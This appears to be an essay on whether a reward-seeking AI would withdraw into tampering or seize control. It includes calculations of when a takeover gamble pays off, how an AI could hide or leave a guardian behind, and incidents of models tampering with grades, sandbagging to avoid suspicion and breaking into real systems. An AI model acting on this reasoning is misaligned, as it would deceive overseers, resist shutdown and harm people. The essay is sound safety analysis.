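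We can also work out how big a gamble each machine would accept. Suppose a machine can lower the risk only by making one attempt to seize control. If the attempt succeeds, *h* falls to 0.01% immediately. If it fails, people switch the machine off immediately and it gets nothing.

| Discount factor | Value at 1% risk per step | Value at 0.01% risk per step | Highest chance of failure it would accept |
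|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 909 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 5,000 | 98% |

A machine with a discount factor of 0.9999 would try to seize control even if it had only a 2% chance of success, because a 2% chance of 5,000 is worth 100, slightly more than the 99 it already has. A machine with a discount factor of 0.9 would hold back unless it was very likely to succeed, but it would still seize control if the attempt used no resources and carried no risk.

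The length of a step matters too. A discount factor of 0.9999 gives the machine a horizon of roughly 10,000 steps, which is less than three hours if each step is a second and about 27 years if each step is a day. Reducing the risk also takes time. If it takes 100 steps, the plan is still worth about 1,900 times one step's reward with a discount factor of 0.9999. With a factor of 0.9, the improvement adds less than a hundred-thousandth of one step's reward.

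A machine that discounts the future won't necessarily stop expanding after a while. Bostrom points out that discounting makes the machine give less weight to the resources an expedition in the distant future would use, as well as to whatever the expedition would gain.

### From tampering to taking control

The most detailed version of the self-defence argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter write in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) that such learning gives an agent "a dangerous incentive" to gain power so that it can interfere with its own reward. Cohen and Hutter developed the argument with Osborne in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022).

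In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains it by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the number, and a computer passes it to the machine as its reward. Everything the machine has seen then fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is the number in front of the camera. The machine can test them by showing the camera a sheet of paper with a different number on it. The reward will match the paper, so the machine's best plan is to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering.

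The argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced machine:

1. It is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers want it to believe, which in the example is that reward comes from the box.
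4. It can test the competing hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, such as seizing control of its reward, a machine with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

In the last assumption, people and the machine compete for resources. People need energy to grow food, while the machine could use the same energy to build defenses around its reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that the machine would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for uses like farming. In a popular article republished by The Decoder, they write that deploying such a machine would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

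Cohen's interviewers suggested that a machine might just change its own code or memory, which sounds much easier than conquering the world. Cohen answered that this wouldn't be enough, because people might shut the machine down the next day. The machine would also have to make sure that nobody could reverse the change.

Even a very small remaining risk could motivate such a machine. When an interviewer suggested that it might just seal itself off, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. If building a defence against comets raised the probability of a million years of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, the machine would build it. But that gain is only nine in ten million. If people could still switch the machine off, and building the defence had even a one-in-a-million chance of provoking them to do so, the machine would do better to wait. It would therefore have reason to avoid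 provoking people until they could no longer stop it, and then build the defence.

### Replies to Cohen's argument

Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to some machines. A machine that has only ever played chess would probably violate the third assumption, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that checks whether a simulated game has been won. He expects the assumption to hold for machines that do varied work in the physical world, since they need detailed knowledge of cameras and computers anyway. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he doubts that developers would produce one by accident.

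Alex Turner's more basic criticism, in a post called "Reward is not the optimization target", is that a machine trained with reward may not want reward at all. One of the interviewers compared training to breeding from whichever dog in a litter does best at a task. After several generations the dogs do the task well, without knowing they were part of a selection process.

Cohen replied with the example of a machine that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few attempts at each game to work out what raises the score, then pursue that in the rest. He argues that treating the score as evidence about the goal, and acting on it, amounts to trying to maximise reward. A critic of the paper gave the counterexample of a monk who may correctly predict that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but still refuse them because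 they would change his goals.

The video games show that a capable machine must be able to pursue a score when the task requires it, but not that it will pursue its reward signal in every other situation. If Cohen's critics are right, the case for withdrawal is also weaker, since a machine that doesn't care about reward has no reason to hack it and then withdraw. The same critics think that such a machine might still seize control of the process that rewards it, to stop further training from changing its goals.

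The fifth assumption is the easiest to doubt. Nobody has proved that a machine couldn't take over the world, but that doesn't make a takeover probable. Cohen finds it hard to believe that people could anticipate and block every scheme available to something much more intelligent than them. That is reasonable for a machine with access to the internet and many people to influence, but less convincing for one whose designers have left it with very few possible actions.

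People might also use other advanced machines as guards. Cohen doubts that this would work if the guards sought reward too, because the first machine could offer to build a helper that would take over and give them all full reward forever. Even two equally powerful machines would have little reason to fight, since one comet defence could protect them both. This objection wouldn't apply to guards that cared about the people they protected, but designers would first have to know how to build them.

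### Security without conquest

A machine may be able to protect its world without taking over ours. It could hide, or pay a company to host it. These options are most practical if its world can run on little hardware.

The same formula can compare hiding with conquest. Suppose hiding has already reduced the chance of shutdown to 0.01% per step, and a successful conquest would reduce it to one in a million. For a machine with a discount factor of 0.9999, hiding is worth 5,000 and a successful conquest about 9,900, so it would attempt conquest unless the chance of failure was about 50% or more. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values are 909 and 999, and a 10% chance of failure would be enough to deter it.

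Wei Dai's claim that only a takeover of the universe would ensure protection is therefore too strong as a general prediction. It fits a machine that looks extremely far ahead or would lose little if a takeover failed. Other machines could reasonably settle for a safe hiding place. But a hidden machine could come to favor conquest as it became more capable, because its chance of failure would fall while the benefit of conquest stayed the same.

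### Machines that might not defend themselves

A very short-sighted machine is the clearest exception. *Superintelligence 12* notes that long-term investments are less attractive to a machine with a short time horizon or goals that need few resources. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted machine shouldn't behave as he predicts, because an experiment would take up too much of its time horizon. At the extreme, a machine with a discount factor of 0 values its future at 1 whatever the risk of shutdown, so it gains nothing from security.

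But a machine this short-sighted would not build a rich simulation either. If a simulated world takes 100 steps to build, a machine with a discount factor of 0.9 per step values the first reward from it at about 0.00003 of the same reward now. It would do better to overwrite its reward immediately. Short-sightedness can therefore make this simplest kind of withdrawal safer, but a machine patient enough to build a world will usually also have a reason to defend it.

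Another possible exception is a machine that can no longer perceive anything outside its simulation. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a machine could resist an off-switch only if it knew that it was a computer with an off-switch, knew that being off would make its goals less likely to be achieved, and chose its actions by working backwards from its goals. A machine that mistakes its simulation for reality is wrong about which computer it is. It might guard a simulated data centre, which would not stop a technician from unplugging the real one.

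Unlike a deceived machine, an undeceived one knows that its host hardware exists and that people can reach it, even if it can't see outside. It would therefore have good reason to keep at least one camera on the outside world.

Even a machine that plans to deceive itself can foresee that its later self won't notice threats, let alone respond to them. If it values the rewards its later self will receive, it should reduce the risk of shutdown before it enters the simulated world. It could leave behind a guardian system, a separate machine that stays in the physical world and protects the hardware.

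A commenter in the 2019 discussion gave an example in which the guardian outlives the machine it protects. The first machine wants as much current as possible to flow through a certain wire inside it. Before it can modify itself, it gets a chance to write code on another computer, and creates a second machine that cares about the current in the same wire. The first machine later burns itself out. The second retrieves the burnt circuit boards from the bin and devotes all the resources it can get to protecting and powering them.

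To leave behind a reliable guardian for its computers, a machine would have to solve its own version of the alignment problem. A guardian that sought reward might tamper with that reward and stop guarding the computers. A guardian whose goal concerned the physical computers would be safer for the machine, because no simulation could satisfy that goal, but people would then face a machine that had no interest in withdrawing. If the original machine needed only modest security, the guardian could be much simpler, such as a backup generator and an automatic payment to the hosting company.

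Some machines would withdraw without leaving any guardian. A program might blind itself by accident, or fall into the habit of tampering without planning ahead. The same commenter thought this was unlikely, because a machine would have to be designed and tested in quite particular ways for it to happen. That is only an opinion, but it is a reason not to treat the accidental case as typical.

### Harm by neglect

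A machine that doesn't defend itself can still hurt people by ignoring them. The Next Web gives the example of a household robot rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses. The robot pours the fluid down the sink, and may focus so much on its quota that it disregards its own safety or its owner's. It isn't hostile to its owner, but its reward doesn't depend on the owner's safety.

The consequences would be worse if the machine ran something essential. Suppose a city relies on a machine to treat its drinking water, and rewards it when the sensors show clean water. If the machine overwrites only its own reward and stops working, the sensors will still show the staff that something is wrong. If it falsifies the sensor readings instead, the staff will see perfect results while the treatment stays at its last setting. The water might remain safe for weeks, until a storm washed pollution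 into the river and nothing adjusted the dose. How many people were harmed would depend on how soon somebody tested the water independently and whether the staff still knew how to run the plant by hand.

A machine running a water plant would have a reason to keep the water clean if it feared shutdown, at least for as long as people could switch it off. A short-sighted machine, or one that could no longer see the plant, would not have that reason. So the conditions that make a machine less likely to fight for its hardware also make it more likely to abandon its work.

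The simulated world could also contain victims. Bostrom calls it "mind crime" when a machine mistreats or deletes simulated beings whose welfare matters morally. A machine whose goal was to conquer realistic rivals might create conscious ones and make them suffer, even if it never affected anything outside the simulation.

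## What do today's AI systems do when reward and reality come apart?

No current AI system has withdrawn into a simulated world, but some experiments and a few incidents bear on individual premises of the argument, starting with whether training makes a machine want reward at all.

### Do trained systems want reward?

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, treat this as one case of a wider assumption, that training yields a model that fully satisfies its training objective. They argue that this assumption fails in practice because a real network has a limited size, learns from a limited sample of situations, and stops training before it has found its best settings. Each shortfall adds some error, and none of the errors can be negative, so they can't cancel out. Training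 a model on reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it maximises reward, although it might still come close.

Alex Turner goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thinks of reward as something that changes the agent's network, not something the agent learns to value. If a robot gets reward for picking up litter, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise litter, go to it and put it away. He concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He also concludes that reward is not a kind of utility function, because it changes the agent instead of ranking outcomes for it. This second conclusion could hold even if some agents came to value reward.

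A common comparison is to a person licking a lollipop. They are thinking about the lollipop, not the reward circuits in their brain, so the reward strengthens thoughts about lollipops. On this view, that is why people mostly want things in the world.

In a list of ideas for other people to write up, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubted that models would learn to wirehead. A model would have to learn to value the actual transistors that store its reward, which he thought extremely unlikely in any natural training environment. During training, the stored number rises when the model does something else, such as pass a test, and the model could just as well learn to pursue that. A commenter replied that rats did learn to press a lever that sent electric current to their brains. But the rats had felt the current many times, while a model that has never tampered with its reward has no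 such experience to learn from.

Hubinger was less convinced by the lollipop example. He guessed that an advanced AI system would be better than a brain at working out which high-level goal had led to a reward, and would strengthen that goal too. Another commenter illustrated the point with a person who can either take a drug alone or text a friend. Suppose the drug gives 10 units of pleasure a day and texting gives 4, but the brain credits the drug-taking strategy on only one day in five. Taking the drug then earns an average of 2 units of credit a day, and the person learns to prefer texting. A learning system that assigned credit every day would learn to prefer the drug. If that is right, people may avoid wireheading partly because their brains assign credit imperfectly, a flaw that engineers would try to remove from an AI system.

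Other critics say that Turner's claim covers only a narrow class of learning agents and doesn't fit language models. It certainly doesn't fit an agent that plans by calculating its expected reward, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker does. Nobody designed language models to plan that way, so only experiments can settle whether the claim fits them.

### A model that marks its own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ting, combines a formal condition for wireheading with a test on two small language models. In the formal part, an agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on what it observes. Task actions can affect those observations only by changing the world. A wireheading action affects the observations directly. Africa and Ting assume that:

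- the wireheading action always yields a reward of 1;
- no task action yields more than *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1;
- the wireheading action is available in every state.

With a discount factor of *γ*, wireheading forever is worth 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*), the most any strategy can earn. Doing the task for one step and then behaving optimally is worth at most *r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The difference is at least 1 − *r*. If honest work averages at most 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 in expected reward for each step of it, however patient the agent is.

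The proof is sound, but it relies heavily on the third assumption, which means that nobody ever takes the wireheading action away. If operators switch off a machine they catch cheating, the assumption fails, and the machine's choice again depends on how far ahead it looks.

For the experiment, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the training method made an output more likely if it had earned more than the recent average reward, and less likely if it had earned less. There were three conditions:

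| Condition | What the model produces | What sets its reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An external score | No self-grade |
| Honest | An answer and a grade for it | An external score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | An answer and a grade for it | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

Grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. The last two conditions use the same prompts, so the difference of about 0.37 between them comes from letting the grade set the reward. The other 0.55 is overconfidence that appears even when the grade doesn't affect the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward on summaries climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. When the grade didn't affect the reward, the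 models showed almost no inflation on reviews or arithmetic, where the right answer is clear.

For summaries, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. Some of the model's apparent overconfidence may come from comparing its grades with such a strict measure. But this affects both self-grading conditions, so it doesn't explain why inflation was higher in one of them.

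Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as sources of reward that add up, but in this condition only the grade earned reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do some arithmetic and training did not discourage correct answers.

The experiment shows that training can produce wireheading behaviour when the model controls its reward, but not that either model wanted reward. The training method strengthens whatever behaviour comes before a high reward, so a habit of writing high grades is enough to explain the behaviour, as Turner's account would predict. The models also didn't have to discover the reward mechanism, because the experimenters gave them control of it. Neither model withdrew, since both kept answering every question, often badly, and giving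 themselves top marks.

Africa and Ting note that they tested only two models, both small, and only a very simple kind of tampering. Larger models might refrain from tampering or do it more subtly. A model that understood its situation might even inflate grades that had no effect on its reward, to influence whether its developers deployed it.

### Models that think about their graders

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues studied a more ambitious kind of cheating, reward tampering by language models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) to support a limiting case, in which a model that seeks reward tries to take control of the reward process.

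Much of the later evidence concerns more ordinary cheating. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the reasoning models write before answering to detect reward hacking in its tests. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes that the models knew users didn't want them to cheat and cheated anyway. This supports one of the Lebowski defender's replies, that a machine can understand what its designers meant by a task without caring about it.

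Højmark and colleagues describe a later example from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Cheating in a way meant to avoid detection requires attention to the outside world rather than retreat from it.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied this kind of attention in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised when the task doesn't mention it. They followed the company's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming overall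 also increased, even on a task where the model's reasoning did not get longer. In one transcript, the model wrote that it had to choose its answer "to maximize final reward".

Later alignment training had uneven effects. On a task that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model's motives improved on the log task or it learned not to write them down. Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

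A model can think about a score without wanting it, though. A student who asks what will be in the exam may still care about the subject. Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that metagaming does no harm on its own and that successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the training they studied. The forum post *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, which is sceptical about how to read their transcripts, highlights both points.

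Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tried to get round this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader and watching what it does. The method has three steps:

1. They write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite.
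2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. They give both copies the same task and measure how much their behaviour differs.

The conflict between authorities is essential because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might assume that users like them too and use them for that reason. The documents also never show an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

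In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to finish its work. A late version of o3 from the same reinforcement learning, again without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished work and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions. Swapping the beliefs changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 70 in the late version and about 2 in the early one. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the main change was that it became honest when it thought the grader wanted honesty.

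The results were similar for trivial matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew between the early and late versions, while the balance among the other authorities changed comparatively little. Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a copy that the research group Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

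This is good evidence against the view that reward gives models habits but no interest in what earns reward. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the fictional documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the broken promises are hard to explain unless the late version of o3 gave real weight to the grader's judgement.

This experiment is weaker evidence that models want reward in the sense withdrawal requires. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. The experiment also doesn't resolve Hubinger's doubt about the transistors, because a grader's judgement isn't a number in memory. A model that breaks a promise to please its grader may or may not be equally satisfied with a fake grader that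 always approves. The argument for withdrawal requires that it would be, but the experiment didn't include a fake grader to test this.

### A score that led outwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents were helping one another to cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to their written reasoning, the most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to credentials and shared equipment.

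Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the required answers, but they carried on for days because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the forum version of the summary, pointed out that the belief was reasonable, because the published version of the test does penalise obvious cheating. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, the agents kept working because they weren't sure they had succeeded, though their doubt was much larger and more specific than the machine's.

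The agents also experimented on the scorer, much as Cohen's imaginary machine holds a sheet of paper up to the camera. Some deliberately ended their own attempts so that the others could see what happened. This looks odd for a machine that cares only about its own score, but some of the agents recruited for this had reportedly nearly used up their budgets or thought they were already disqualified, so they may have had little to lose.

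Many of these agents looked for an easier way around the task, as in Bach's joke, but this didn't keep them within their own systems. Something outside their control decided their score, so they searched for information about it, partly on another company's computers. A machine that could reach its own stored score, with nobody checking, would not have had this reason to search outside its own system.

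The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. Greenblatt notes that nearly all the data came from a single week and that an internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity. The forum commenters add that the investigators couldn't question that model. The investigators also relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, although it had played a small part in the attack. An agent's written reasons may differ from its actual motives. The setting was unusual because the agents were told to hack, and the investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs couldn't be broken in the intended way. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and didn't take part.

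### Mistaking the world for a simulation

A machine that believes its surroundings are unreal can still act on the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the models did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

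One of the models, Mythos 5, reasoned that if it was on the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged them. The malicious software it published ran on 15 real systems, but the model never reconsidered. When those systems began running the software, it decided that they were scripted characters in the exercise.

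Mythos 5 mistook a real environment for a simulation, the opposite of the mistake a deceived machine in a constructed world would make. In both cases, where the machine's actions take effect depends on what its outputs are connected to, not on what it believes. A machine that thought it was running a simulated factory could still send orders to a real one if somebody had left the connection open. Believing it is in a simulation may even remove a restraint on a machine, as it seems to have done with Mythos 5. This complicates any plan to make a machine safer by having it doubt that its world is real.

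The case also somewhat supports the premise that a machine could hold on to a false belief about its surroundings. Mythos 5 kept its belief despite contrary evidence, and nobody had edited its memory. But Anthropic had planted the belief, and such exercises normally include realistic details, so those details don't prove that a target is real. We can't tell from the transcript whether Mythos 5 was simply mistaken or whether the goal of finishing the exercise biased its reasoning.

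The other two models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but it never called off the attack. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model worked out that its target was real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents, and says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

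### How far this carries over to a superintelligence

Models could well pay more attention to graders as they improve. Working out what the grader rewards helps with almost any task, so more reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to learn to do it. Training also can't easily remove the habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets the same reward as one that aims to do the task well. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow for these reasons. Their measurements fit that prediction, but they cover only four versions of one model, which is limited evidence for predicting the motives of a superintelligence.

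A superintelligence is less likely to repeat the mistakes of today's systems. It would probably recognise a genuine security certificate, and would not need days to find out how an automatic scorer worked. If it was wrong about which world it was in, the cause would have to be something other than the confusion that misled Mythos 5.

The biggest difference may be that a language model usually stops receiving reward when its training ends, even though people go on using it. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a reward-seeker has no grader, the approval it was pursuing is undefined. A superintelligence built this way might try to please an imagined grader, look for a real one, or fall back on other goals it had picked up in training. Bach's joke applies most directly to a machine that keeps receiving reward while it works, which most language models in use today do not.

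## Could people rely on withdrawal instead of takeover?

David Manheim has suggested that reward hacking could act as a safety valve. A machine that learned early in training to get its reward without doing its task would stall before becoming superintelligent. If he is right, people may already depend on something like withdrawal without having planned to, and researchers who make rewards harder to hack may be removing a protection.

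### The safety valve

Manheim was moderately confident in the argument as a whole, and more confident in its earlier steps than its later ones:

| Step | Manheim's confidence |
|---|---|
| An unsafe machine is far more likely to tamper with its reward than to find more distant ways of changing the world to meet its objective | Fairly high |
| A machine that can hack its reward doesn't need more intelligence, so hackable rewards act as at least a mild safety valve | No separate rating |
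| Designers easily build systems that they can't break themselves, but rarely ones that nobody else can, so a mildly superintelligent machine could break its safeguards if it wanted to | More speculative |
| Moderate progress in AI safety may be far more dangerous than very little | Most speculative, "still with some confidence" |

The argument depends on two levels of ability: the level at which a machine can hack its reward and the level at which it could take over. If the hacking level is lower, the machine hacks first, and if hacking also stops its growth, it never reaches the takeover level. Securing the reward raises the hacking level, and once it is above the takeover level, the machine can become dangerous while it still has goals in the world. Manheim called this an "uncanny valley", but did not know how wide it was or how close people were to it.

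Africa and Ting's experiment with self-grading models suggests how reward hacking could stop a model's growth. Once a model gives itself top marks for everything, no output beats its recent average reward, so training has no outputs left to reinforce. Their Llama model came close to this point on summaries.

But Africa and Ting let the model carry on, and a company that wanted good summaries would have fixed the grading. Wei Dai raised this problem with Manheim. Dai found the claim about training more plausible than Bach's joke, but said that people want AI systems that do things besides hacking their rewards, so if safety researchers didn't secure the rewards, other developers would. Manheim replied that he had mainly wanted to point out a downside he hadn't seen anyone mention. He added, with low confidence, that work on safer self-driving cars or on reducing side effects might do more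 harm than good if people did it poorly.

Evidence since then supports Wei Dai's view. The models that METR caught cheating in 2025 were among the most capable of their time, and developers have since trained better ones. Hacking some tasks evidently doesn't stop a system from improving when its developers keep correcting the tasks.

The forum question *Artificial intelligence wireheading* independently proposed the same idea. It predicted that advanced machines would "brick" themselves, or become as unresponsive as a broken phone. Developers would need stronger and stronger safeguards to prevent this, and each safeguard would become less effective as the machine grew more intelligent. If so, machines would eventually withdraw again, because a clever enough machine could always reach its reward. But if a safeguard fails only after the machine has become capable of takeover, it fails too late,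 because the machine can by then defend its reward against people.

### An easy reward for a dangerous machine

Some people would rather build in a safe outlet deliberately than rely on the machine to find one. A 2022 forum thread proposed a "wireheading trap", an action that is very hard for a machine below a chosen level of ability and very easy for one above it. The action must be worth far more to the machine than anything else it could do, and must leave the rest of the world almost unchanged. The thread's example is carving a childish insult into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high. A machine with no physical tools can't do this, but one that could build molecular machinery could do it easily and would then have no reason to do anything worse.

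The size of the reward is difficult to set. Suppose a day of honest work is worth 1 to the machine and an attempted takeover is worth 1,000, after allowing for the risk of failure. The trap's reward has to be worth more than 1,000, say 2,000, or a dangerous machine will prefer the takeover. But then a weak machine will give up a day's work for any chance above 1 in 2,000 of getting that reward. The thread's author foresaw machines wasting all their time on futile attempts and had no solution.

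The trap works only if the chance of success stays tiny at every level of ability below the chosen one and then jumps to near certainty. Few real tasks are like that. If the task is to carve a mountain, for example, a machine that can only send email might persuade somebody to hire climbers. The chosen level also has to be below the level needed for takeover, but a machine that could seize power by breaking into computer networks might still be unable to carve the mountain.

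One commenter suggested that the machine should ignore the trap when evaluating its plans, until the trap becomes easy to spring. The machine would also have to believe that it would always ignore the trap. If it foresaw the change, it would avoid the trap, since springing it would interrupt the plans it valued at the time. The commenter didn't know how to guarantee this belief, and a superintelligence is likely to correct a false belief about its own workings.

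Other suggestions addressed the risk that the machine would defend itself. One was to count the reward only if the machine carved the letters and then shut itself down, which would leave it with nothing to protect. Another was for designers to provide a command that overwrites the stored reward and switches the machine off, while using only the true reward in training.

A machine that never gets reward from the command during training may never come to want it. Evan Hubinger doubted for the same reason that models would learn to value the transistors storing their reward. But a machine that does get reward from the command may learn to use it at the first opportunity, before doing any useful work.

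### A reward that can only be 0 or 1

Another forum proposal starts from the premise that threatening to punish a machine for seizing its reward is a weak deterrent, because a machine that succeeded could award itself more than any punishment took away. It might even convert the universe into hardware for storing a larger reward value.

The proposed remedy is a machine that treats every reward other than 0 or 1 as if it were 0. Designers would have to build this rule into the way the machine makes decisions, because the machine could change a rule that was only part of the reward mechanism. A bigger number would then be useless to it. But it would still want to be sure of getting a 1, so it would leave the reward mechanism alone only if

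*P*(reward = 1 | takeover) < *P*(reward = 1 | no takeover).

People would therefore have to catch most attempted takeovers and seldom accuse an honest machine. Under the proposal, people would roll a die after each alarm and punish the machine only if they rolled a six, to protect honest machines. On any other roll, they would carry on as if nothing had happened.

Suppose people detect 60% of attempted takeovers and wrongly accuse an honest machine 12% of the time, and any takeover they don't punish succeeds. If they punish the machine after every alarm, takeover earns the 1 in 40% of cases and honest work earns it in 88%. With the die, takeover earns it in 90% of cases and honest work in 98%, so both kinds of machine do better, but the dishonest one gains far more. If the machine also fails at one honest task in ten, honest work with the die earns the 1 in only 88% of cases, and takeover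 becomes the better choice.

Withdrawal is not safe to rely on, according to the proposal itself. A superintelligence might take over within milliseconds, before anyone could punish it, and would probably fool an automatic alarm. Strong encryption could help confine the machine, but it would also hide the machine's reasoning from people trying to detect a takeover.

The rule also does little to stop the machine from defending itself if it can earn a new reward of 1 at every step, because it still gains by staying switched on.

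### Removing the future

The 2026 containment proposal built on the attractor argument tries to use "temporal decoupling", the loss of any concept of a future, to remove a machine's motive to defend itself. The proposal admits that current hardware can't support this.

The author's remaining hope is to stretch the machine's sense of time to a limit at which the idea of a next moment means nothing to it. No series of finite steps reaches that limit, a problem the author compares to Zeno's paradox, so the machine would have to jump there. Perhaps it would do so by concluding that "what happens next" isn't a proper question, and it would then have no standpoint from which to notice the mistake. The author mentions neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of nervous systems, as a possible basis but offers no design.

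Suitable hardware wouldn't be enough to make withdrawal reliable. The machine has to reason its way into this state, and while it is doing so it can still care about its future. It could leave a guardian behind to protect itself before it lost that ability.

The author also hopes to keep the proposed test for withdrawal, in which observers check that the machine has stopped responding. A machine that was still plotting could pass this test by declining to answer, though a dangerous machine supposedly couldn't fake it. To tell whether the machine had really withdrawn, observers would have to examine what it was computing, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

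### Making a machine doubt that the world is real

Other proposals reverse the idea of withdrawal. People try to make the machine suspect that the world around it is somebody else's simulation, so that it behaves well in case the simulators are watching.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) treats this as one of several weaknesses that people could plant in a very capable machine without making it much worse at ordinary tasks. A machine that expected simulators to shut it down for misbehaving would in effect believe it had an off-switch that it couldn't block. For example, a machine with the goal of making people happy might decide to stimulate their brains by force. If it thought the simulators would object, it would look for a way to make people happy without coercion or deception.

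Casper suggests teaching the machine an argument that it probably lives in a simulation. If developers simulate many advanced machines for each one they release, or if people later simulate many early ones, then most machines of its kind live in simulations. Developers could support the argument by telling the machine that they simulated its precursors before building them.

Casper also recommends a satiable goal, which a machine can achieve almost completely without a takeover. A machine might be able to make a billion times as many paperclips by taking over as by cooperating, but get nothing if it tried to take over in a simulation. If its utility is the number of paperclips, and cooperation is worth the same in a simulation as in the real world, it will cooperate only if it is more than 99.9999999% sure that it is in a simulation. If its utility levels off, so that cooperation is worth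 0.9 and a real takeover is worth 1, it will cooperate once it is more than 10% sure.

Casper concedes that the belief would weaken if simulators never appeared. A machine might start out 90% sure and expect a 20% chance each year that any simulators would reveal themselves. After ten years without seeing them it would be 49% sure, and after twenty only 9%, which is too low for even the machine whose utility levels off to withdraw. The belief would weaken more slowly if the machine expected simulators to intervene only after bad behaviour, because a machine that behaved well would then learn little from their absence.

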